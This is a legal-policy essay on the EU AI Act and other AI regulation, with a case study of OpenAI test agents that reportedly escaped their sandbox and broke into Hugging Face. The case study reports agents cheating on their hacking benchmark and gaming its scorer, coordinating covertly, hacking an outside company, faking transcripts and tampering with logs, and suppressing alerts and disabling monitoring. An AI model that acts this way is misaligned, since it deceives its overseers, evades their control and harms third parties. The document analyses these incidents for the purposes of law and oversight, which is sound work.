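Under the rules on critical suppliers, financial regulators could supervise an AI developer without deciding what counts as AI. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, defines AI, and its duties apply only to systems and models that fit the definition. It became law in August 2024, so there is now some evidence on whether a law written for AI works better than the older rules.

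The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives opacity as a reason for an AI-specific law. When nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, it is hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly. The Commission thinks existing law gives some protection, but not enough.

### A draft that regulated uses

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI according to how it is used, and the final Act keeps most of that approach. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It classes others as high-risk, either because the AI is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift, or because the use is on a list that includes screening job applicants, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and provide for human oversight. Makers of chatbots mostly just have to ensure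 that users know they are talking to a machine, and the Act adds no duties for most other AI.

The Commission called its approach technology-neutral because the duties depended on how a system was used, not on the method behind it. Its draft definition was less neutral because it listed machine learning, logic-based methods and statistics as the techniques that counted as AI. The final Act instead defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition is fairly neutral between kinds of AI, but not between AI and other technology. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act wouldn't cover Knight Capital's Power Peg program.

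Member states and industry had pushed for a narrower definition limited to machine learning. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the broad definition broke the principle of neutrality because it covered systems that people can interpret. This is an argument for a property-based rule that applies when a system is opaque.

The bigger problem was software without a fixed use. Suppose a developer rents one model to 5,000 businesses, and one of them uses it to rank job applicants. The developer never intended the model for hiring, so under the draft it had not put a high-risk system on the market and had no duties. The business took on the maker's duties, including checks on training data it had never seen, even though it was less able than the developer to carry them out.

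ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, made this gap hard to ignore. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted a separate tier of duties for powerful models, arguing that the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. They were right that such a tier would depart from technology neutrality, but the negotiators added it anyway.

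### What model developers owe

The Act now has a chapter on general-purpose models, with two levels of duty. Every provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities and give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Open-source models are mostly exempt from the documentation duty. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, open-source or not, must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice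 or by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A developer can't easily check whether its model meets that description, so under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 operations doesn't qualify if it can only transcribe speech, while a smaller model with unusually broad abilities can still be general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've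 developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

For systemic risk, the number is in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers usually estimate the total as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

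where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of *tokens*, the fragments of words that the model reads in training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

| Model | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
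| 30 billion parameters | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| 30 billion parameters | 60 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 40 billion active per token | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | No |

A model trained on 20 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 83 billion parameters. The last model in the table is the largest but stays below the threshold because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek built its V3 model this way in 2024. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a third of the threshold, although DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as leading closed models.

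The Act's training-compute threshold also becomes outdated as training grows more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, if a model needed 1.2 × 10^25 operations in August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, an equally capable model would need only 3 × 10^24 in December 2026 and would fall below the threshold. The threshold also excludes the computing that a model uses when it answers, although many recent models get better results by working on a question for longer.

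The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It still prefers compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily, and can do so before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

Training compute is a better guide to which developers can afford the duties than to which models are dangerous. If one chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations takes about 8.3 million chip-hours, or roughly $17 million at $2 an hour. A company that spends this much on one run can usually pay for safety tests too. The threshold therefore spares small developers, and wrongly including a harmless model does relatively little harm compared with what could follow from missing a dangerous one.

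### Designating a model below the line

The Act's answer to missed models is designation. The Commission can decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what to consider, including:

- the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data;
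- results on tests of ability, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- how many businesses and people use it.

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

User numbers matter most for correlated failure. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to a model. A cheap model with 30 billion parameters, built into the products of 10,000 companies, could spread one fault much further than a huge model with few customers. The number of customers is therefore a better measure of this risk than the number of training operations, but only the latter is an automatic trigger under the Act. The Commission decides how much weight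 to give customer numbers.

Designation has two weaknesses. The Commission has to notice the model, because providers have no duty to report that a model below the threshold might be dangerous. The power also covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission couldn't designate a specialised protein-design model that could help someone make a toxin, however capable it was.

### Whether the departure from neutrality helped

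The best argument for the model chapter is that, without it, the Act would have been out of date before it applied. The draft's list of uses could not keep up with models that acquire new uses every week. Some of their risks also arise before anyone has chosen a use, so somebody has to examine the model during development. The chapter is also relatively easy to revise, because the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, whereas it can add high-risk uses only within the areas already on the list. On this view, whether a rule names a technology matters less than whether its wording can cover new systems.

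Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, doubt that rules aimed at models achieve much. Tools for hiring, lending and choosing tenants raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. But a general-purpose model might write children's stories, draft contracts or find bugs in software, and these uses go wrong in different ways. Often the only thing they share is the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to measure, but they are often poor proxies for the harms, so the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

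Wang and colleagues also question the tests that such rules rely on. Evaluators can check a credit model's predictions against actual loan defaults, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check. They instead use sets of sample questions that often bear little resemblance to real work. This is a serious problem for the Act because testing is the main duty it adds above the threshold. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and their effects, and use technical measures sparingly.

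The two positions fit different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. A bank chooses whether to act on a model's wrong answer when it decides on a loan, so a rule for lenders can deal with that harm. But a model's ability to help a stranger break into a hospital's computers depends mostly on the model, and no rule for hospitals will reduce it. The case for model-level duties is strong for the second kind of harm and weak for the first. Neither argument shows that 10^25 is a good measure of danger, but the threshold is only needed to determine which developers must look for danger. It will do that badly if the Commission neither adjusts it nor uses its power to designate models.

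### When AI-only duties favour a worse method

Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, objects to all AI-specific duties because, as in the warehouse example, they can lead people to choose a riskier method that doesn't use AI. Williamson would target the harm directly. For example, if cheap AI makes mass surveillance possible, a country may need a surveillance law, and that law should also apply to officials who conduct surveillance by hand.

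How much this matters depends on how many people the duties deter from using AI. Software that sorts emergency calls is on the Act's high-risk list. Suppose 100 ambulance services each take 1,000 serious calls a year. At each service, dispatchers working alone misjudge 50 of these calls, and dispatchers with an AI tool misjudge 30. The Act's duties improve the tool and cut the errors to 25, but the extra cost leads some services to go without it.

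| Services that give up the tool | Serious calls misjudged per year |
|---|---|
| No duties, and all 100 use the tool | 3,000 |
| Duties, and none give it up | 2,500 |
| Duties, and 10 give it up | 2,750 |
| Duties, and 20 give it up | 3,000 |
| Duties, and 40 give it up | 3,500 |

Here the duties save lives only if fewer than a fifth of the services abandon the tool. That threshold will differ between uses, and nobody can observe it yet because the high-risk duties haven't started. A neutral rule that made every service measure its errors, with or without AI, would avoid the problem. Williamson's objection is weak against the model chapter because no manual alternative could do the same work as a general-purpose model while escaping the chapter's duties.

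### The 2026 omnibus

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. It moved the start to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

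The stated reason was that companies still lacked technical standards for how to comply, and many countries had not set up their authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The Act required results such as "robustness" and left the methods to these standards, so it faced the trade-off Koops described between lasting and predictable law.

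The omnibus also cut some duties:

- Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- AI that only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Software that sends a lift to the busiest floor would normally be exempt, but software that controls the brakes would not.
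- Machinery moves out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead.
- The Commission can switch off duties that duplicate those in other product laws, if protection doesn't fall.

Although the omnibus was partly deregulatory, it also expanded the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, White & Case tells businesses that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work required. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

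One transitional rule works badly for systems that change. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can generally keep selling that design after the deadline without meeting the new duties. It loses the exemption if it significantly changes the design, so a vendor with an outdated model has a reason not to replace it.

The delay applied to the part of the Act that regulates uses, while the chapter on models started on time. The model rules involve far fewer companies and one central enforcer, and developers could follow the code of practice while waiting for standards, so the difference in timing doesn't show that model rules are better. Because of the delay, European job applicants and borrowers have to rely mainly on the older laws that the Act was meant to supplement until December 2027.

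### Enforcement so far

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the model duties since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

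Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents.

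Questions are a reasonable start for a power that is four months old, but it is less certain that the office can go much further. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the size of its evaluation unit at 36 people, roughly one for each provider that received a request. Self-certification had already failed at Knight Capital, and an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, points out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The letter urges the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results.

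The Commission first addressed one prominent AI problem under a more general law. In January 2026, after X's Grok tool had produced manipulated sexual images, it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms whether or not they use AI. The AI Act's own ban on systems that make such images took effect only on December 2 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

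### Which properties the Act deals with

The Act does more about opacity than about the other problems, but it mainly requires paperwork. Makers of high-risk systems must keep logs and write instructions that let users interpret the results. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role, unless other EU law already entitles them to one. A business that builds on a general-purpose model gets information about the model's abilities and limits. This would help a bank's validators, but they still wouldn't see the training data, and none of these documents explains why a model gave a particular answer.

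The Act also deals fairly well with **change after release**. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, changes that its maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This is close to the FDA's approach to medical devices. For models with systemic risk, the duty to assess risks continues after release. But the Act leaves a gap when other companies change a model. The Commission generally treats a company that retrains someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that.

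The Act only partly covers correlated failure. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm that spreads from one model through the many products built on it, and the model's developer can fix a fault at the source. But the duty to reduce this risk applies only to models classified as posing systemic risk. The high-risk rules apply to one system at a time, so they don't account for the same tool rejecting an applicant at ten employers. The Act also doesn't require insurance against a shared failure, and it leaves compensation for victims to liability law.

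Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, similarly argues that the Act doesn't resolve the difficulties that opaque and unpredictable systems cause in liability and discrimination law. Herbosch would add a few narrow duties to the existing law, such as robust documentation and clear accountability. The EU's product liability directive already does some of this through its rules on evidence.

The AI Act addresses **speed** the least. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it, but the Act sets no general limit on how much the system can do before someone reacts. The system's maker normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most disruptive kind. Knight Capital's trading failure took 45 minutes, and the controls that could have prevented it came from financial law.

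## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Most product safety rules, including much of the AI Act, apply once a product goes on the market. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not working for any customer, and nobody seems to have told them to attack an outside company. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face.

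### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well experimental models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

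Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and investigated the incident with two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact their report, but they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked.

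The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face thought they wanted the answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Either way, the apparent aim was a better score rather than money or destruction. The agents accessed five customer datasets and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

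The attack involved three of the four properties that strain neutral rules. Hundreds of agents misbehaved together, and they worked for about two and a half days before anyone stopped them. The record of what they did is unreliable, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. The fourth property, change after release, hardly matters here because OpenAI was still testing the models.

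### Computer-crime law

A person who did what the agents did would probably have committed a crime. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. A prosecutor could easily prove that the agents gained access and obtained information, but would have difficulty finding someone who intended the access, because an AI agent isn't a person in law. A company can be guilty of a crime through its employees, but normally only if an employee had the intent.

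Ordinary software raised a similar problem in 1988, when graduate student Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed thousands of computers. Morris said he had not meant to damage anything. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, and he had written the program to get into strangers' computers. Nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended unauthorised access, and the company had set up a test that was supposed to keep the agents in.

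A prosecutor could look for an employee who noticed the attack and let it continue. California later sued OpenAI, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Missing the signs would hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, but it is close to a defence in a hacking prosecution. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it, but poor monitoring alone isn't enough for that.

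Hugging Face could also sue under the federal act if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, but it would face the same question of intent. The act bars suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. California's hacking statute requires that someone acted knowingly, and the EU's 2013 directive on cyberattacks covers only intentional ones.

Lawmakers could make it a crime to recklessly run software that might break into other people's systems. This law would be technology-neutral and would cover careless AI developers. Lawmakers would have to draft it narrowly, because the requirement of intent also protects people whose infected laptops attack other computers without their knowledge.

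### Negligence

A negligence claim requires neither a criminal state of mind nor a sale by the defendant. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI was careless, and that the carelessness caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

The evidence of carelessness looks strong. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with models. There can be a good reason for this, since evaluators learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But a less restricted model needs stronger containment. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents that came before the attack can show what OpenAI should have expected in July.

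American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose better isolation costs $50,000 per test and an escape would cause $10 million of harm. If the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is only $10,000, and a careful company could reasonably skip the extra isolation. If earlier escapes show that the chance is nearer 1 in 50, the expected harm is $200,000, and skipping it is careless. A company that keeps good records of its near misses is therefore also creating evidence that could be used against it.

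In response to the suit, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was being singled out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* supports this, reporting that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. But a danger is easier to foresee when every competitor knows about it, and common practice does not settle how much care the law requires. In 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. The court reasoned that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

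OpenAI also couldn't escape a claim in California by blaming the agents, since the state no longer allows that defence.

Hugging Face's main difficulty would be the type of loss it suffered, because California courts generally don't compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood. Hugging Face could reply that the agents interfered with its own computers, and that it had to pay staff to investigate and repair them. Its customers would find it harder to recover damages, because an agent that reads a customer's dataset while looking for test answers may cause that customer no loss.

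### Product liability before a product exists

When a prototype car leaves a test track and hits a house, the homeowner sues the manufacturer for negligence, because product liability generally doesn't cover a car that nobody has sold or supplied. OpenAI's experimental models were also unreleased. The EU's product liability directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive also compensates only natural persons, so Hugging Face, as a company, would have no claim under it even if OpenAI had released the models.

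Some of the models may already have been released. According to Stan's description of OpenAI's July account, OpenAI named the flagship model Sol among those involved. Even if customers could already use Sol, OpenAI could say that the laboratory version, with safeguards removed, was not the product it supplied to them.

Strict product liability applies to businesses that supply goods to the public, so it deliberately excludes prototypes. This exclusion works well for cars because few people live near a test track. But a model under test can reach anyone on the internet if its sandbox fails. It may also be more dangerous than the released version because it has newer abilities and fewer safeguards.

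Small changes to the facts would make a neutral law easier to use:

| What might have happened instead | Effect on a case |
|---|---|
| An employee saw the attack and chose to let it continue | A hacking charge becomes plausible |
| The agents disabled hospital equipment and injured a patient | The patient has a loss that negligence law compensates |
| An agent that OpenAI sells wiped a family's computer | Product liability may apply, at least in the EU |

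### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His suit does not depend on there being a hacker, a product or an injured customer. The first page of the complaint lists two statutes, neither of which is about AI.

One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. Xinhua reports the allegation that the company told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer lost money. The eight states have much the same advantage in their consumer protection suits over ChatGPT.

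The other statute lets public officials act against a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right that many people share. Storing gunpowder beside a town is an old example. California courts have since applied the idea much more broadly. They ordered three companies that had promoted lead paint to pay to remove the hazard from old houses, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Other states have been less willing to extend nuisance law. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products.

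That objection is weaker here because the danger comes from what OpenAI does on its own computers, which is closer to the gunpowder example. The state still has to show a threat to the public, not just to one company. The complaint lists other targets, including informational websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be targeted next.

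OpenAI and Bonta also disagree about whether the danger continues, which matters because a court can't abate an attack that ended in July. OpenAI says it has isolated its tests better, restricted internet access and added monitoring. Bonta points to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone reports.

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total depends heavily on what a court counts:

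| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each person misled, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

In a 1973 case about encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted the people the sellers had made false claims to. A judge would probably award much less than $5 billion, but OpenAI could still owe far more for its statements about safety than for the attack. A company that had run the same tests without making promises about safety would face only the smaller figures. None of the penalties would go to Hugging Face.

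OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes misalignment seriously, has published technical and independent reports, and will keep working with Bonta's office. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after being served to respond, so in early December the case had barely begun, and no judge had ruled on any of the allegations.

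### California's law on frontier developers

California also has an AI-specific law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers a developer from the start of training, whether or not it releases the model.

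Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk. These requirements are unusually direct in covering models that the public can't yet use.

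The duty to report incidents is much narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, which can be any of four things:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

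The first three clearly don't fit the break-in, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The last might, because the agents tried to trick the scoring program and tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt. The law excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out, but ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. The developer would still have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and careful people could disagree about that. A company that accidentally breaks into another company's servers may therefore not have to report it under SB 53.

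SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. The law gives victims no right to compensation. The first page of the complaint doesn't list SB 53, but it could still matter in the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

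### The European inquiry

The AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers say this exemption covers the tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it probably doesn't include the agents' escape onto the internet.

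There is also a reasonable case that the rules cover some activity before release. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before release. The Commission can also evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These provisions would make less sense if everything before release were exempt.

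The exemption's plain wording favours the companies. If it protects them, a developer must guard against loss of control in a model it sells but not in a stronger one it is testing. If the Commission's reading is accepted instead, university researchers would still be largely unaffected, because few of them train models anywhere near the threshold. Sol's presence could matter more here than in a product liability case, because OpenAI would find it harder to describe the whole episode as research before release if Sol was already on the European market.

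Timing is another obstacle, because the Commission's power to fine model providers began about three weeks after the attack. OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive, but that objection would not apply to a fine for poor containment that continued into August. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained of Europe's silence about the attack, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

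OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, according to an earlier report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The code of practice OpenAI signed gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a clearer trigger than SB 53's.

The AI Office judged the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient and sent it a formal request for information. It sent another to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission had already asked whether their models run in environments they can't break out of. By December 6, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report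 that the Commission might open them in December or January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

### Enforcing existing law or writing a new liability rule

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of the inquiry, considers Europe's present rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). California Attorney General Bonta's office takes a similar view of much older law. Its *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the Unfair Competition Law as intentionally broad, so that it covers new forms of misconduct as well as familiar ones. The European rules are specific to AI but may not cover the tests. The California law certainly covers companies that mislead the public, but no judge has yet decided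 whether it covers a dangerous experiment.

Others want liability for harm that a company causes while it develops AI. Kim van Sparrentak asked for this in the European Parliament's October debate. Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, also argued in 2024 that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an *abnormally dangerous activity*. Courts already treat blasting with explosives this way, so a company has to pay for the damage its blasting causes, however careful it was and whether or not it sells anything.

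Strict liability for testing would do little for Hugging Face, which already has good evidence of carelessness. It would have more trouble recovering its loss, because the rule on dangerous activities normally covers only physical harm. To help companies like it, lawmakers would have to make the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in recoverable. They could do this for any software that enters someone else's system without permission, which would have covered Morris's program too.

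Weil's proposal would be more useful if a later escape injured people. If the company had taken every precaution known at the time, the victims' negligence claim would fail. Strict liability would still make the company pay, and would give it a reason to look for new precautions or postpone the test. But it would also burden tests meant to find dangerous abilities before release. Developers might then test less, so a sensible rule would also have to make it costly to release a model without proper testing.

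METR instead wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the restrictive terms on which OpenAI had given access. The commenter suggested compulsory investigations above some level of severity, like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) into American plane crashes.

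The comparison with plane crashes is useful because the NTSB can compel evidence, and the law keeps the board's reports out of damages suits. Airlines still face those suits, but claimants must prove fault with other evidence. An AI developer might be more open with a similar board for AI than with an attorney general who is suing it. Companies would probably still resist handing over details of unreleased models, so the board would need the power to demand them.
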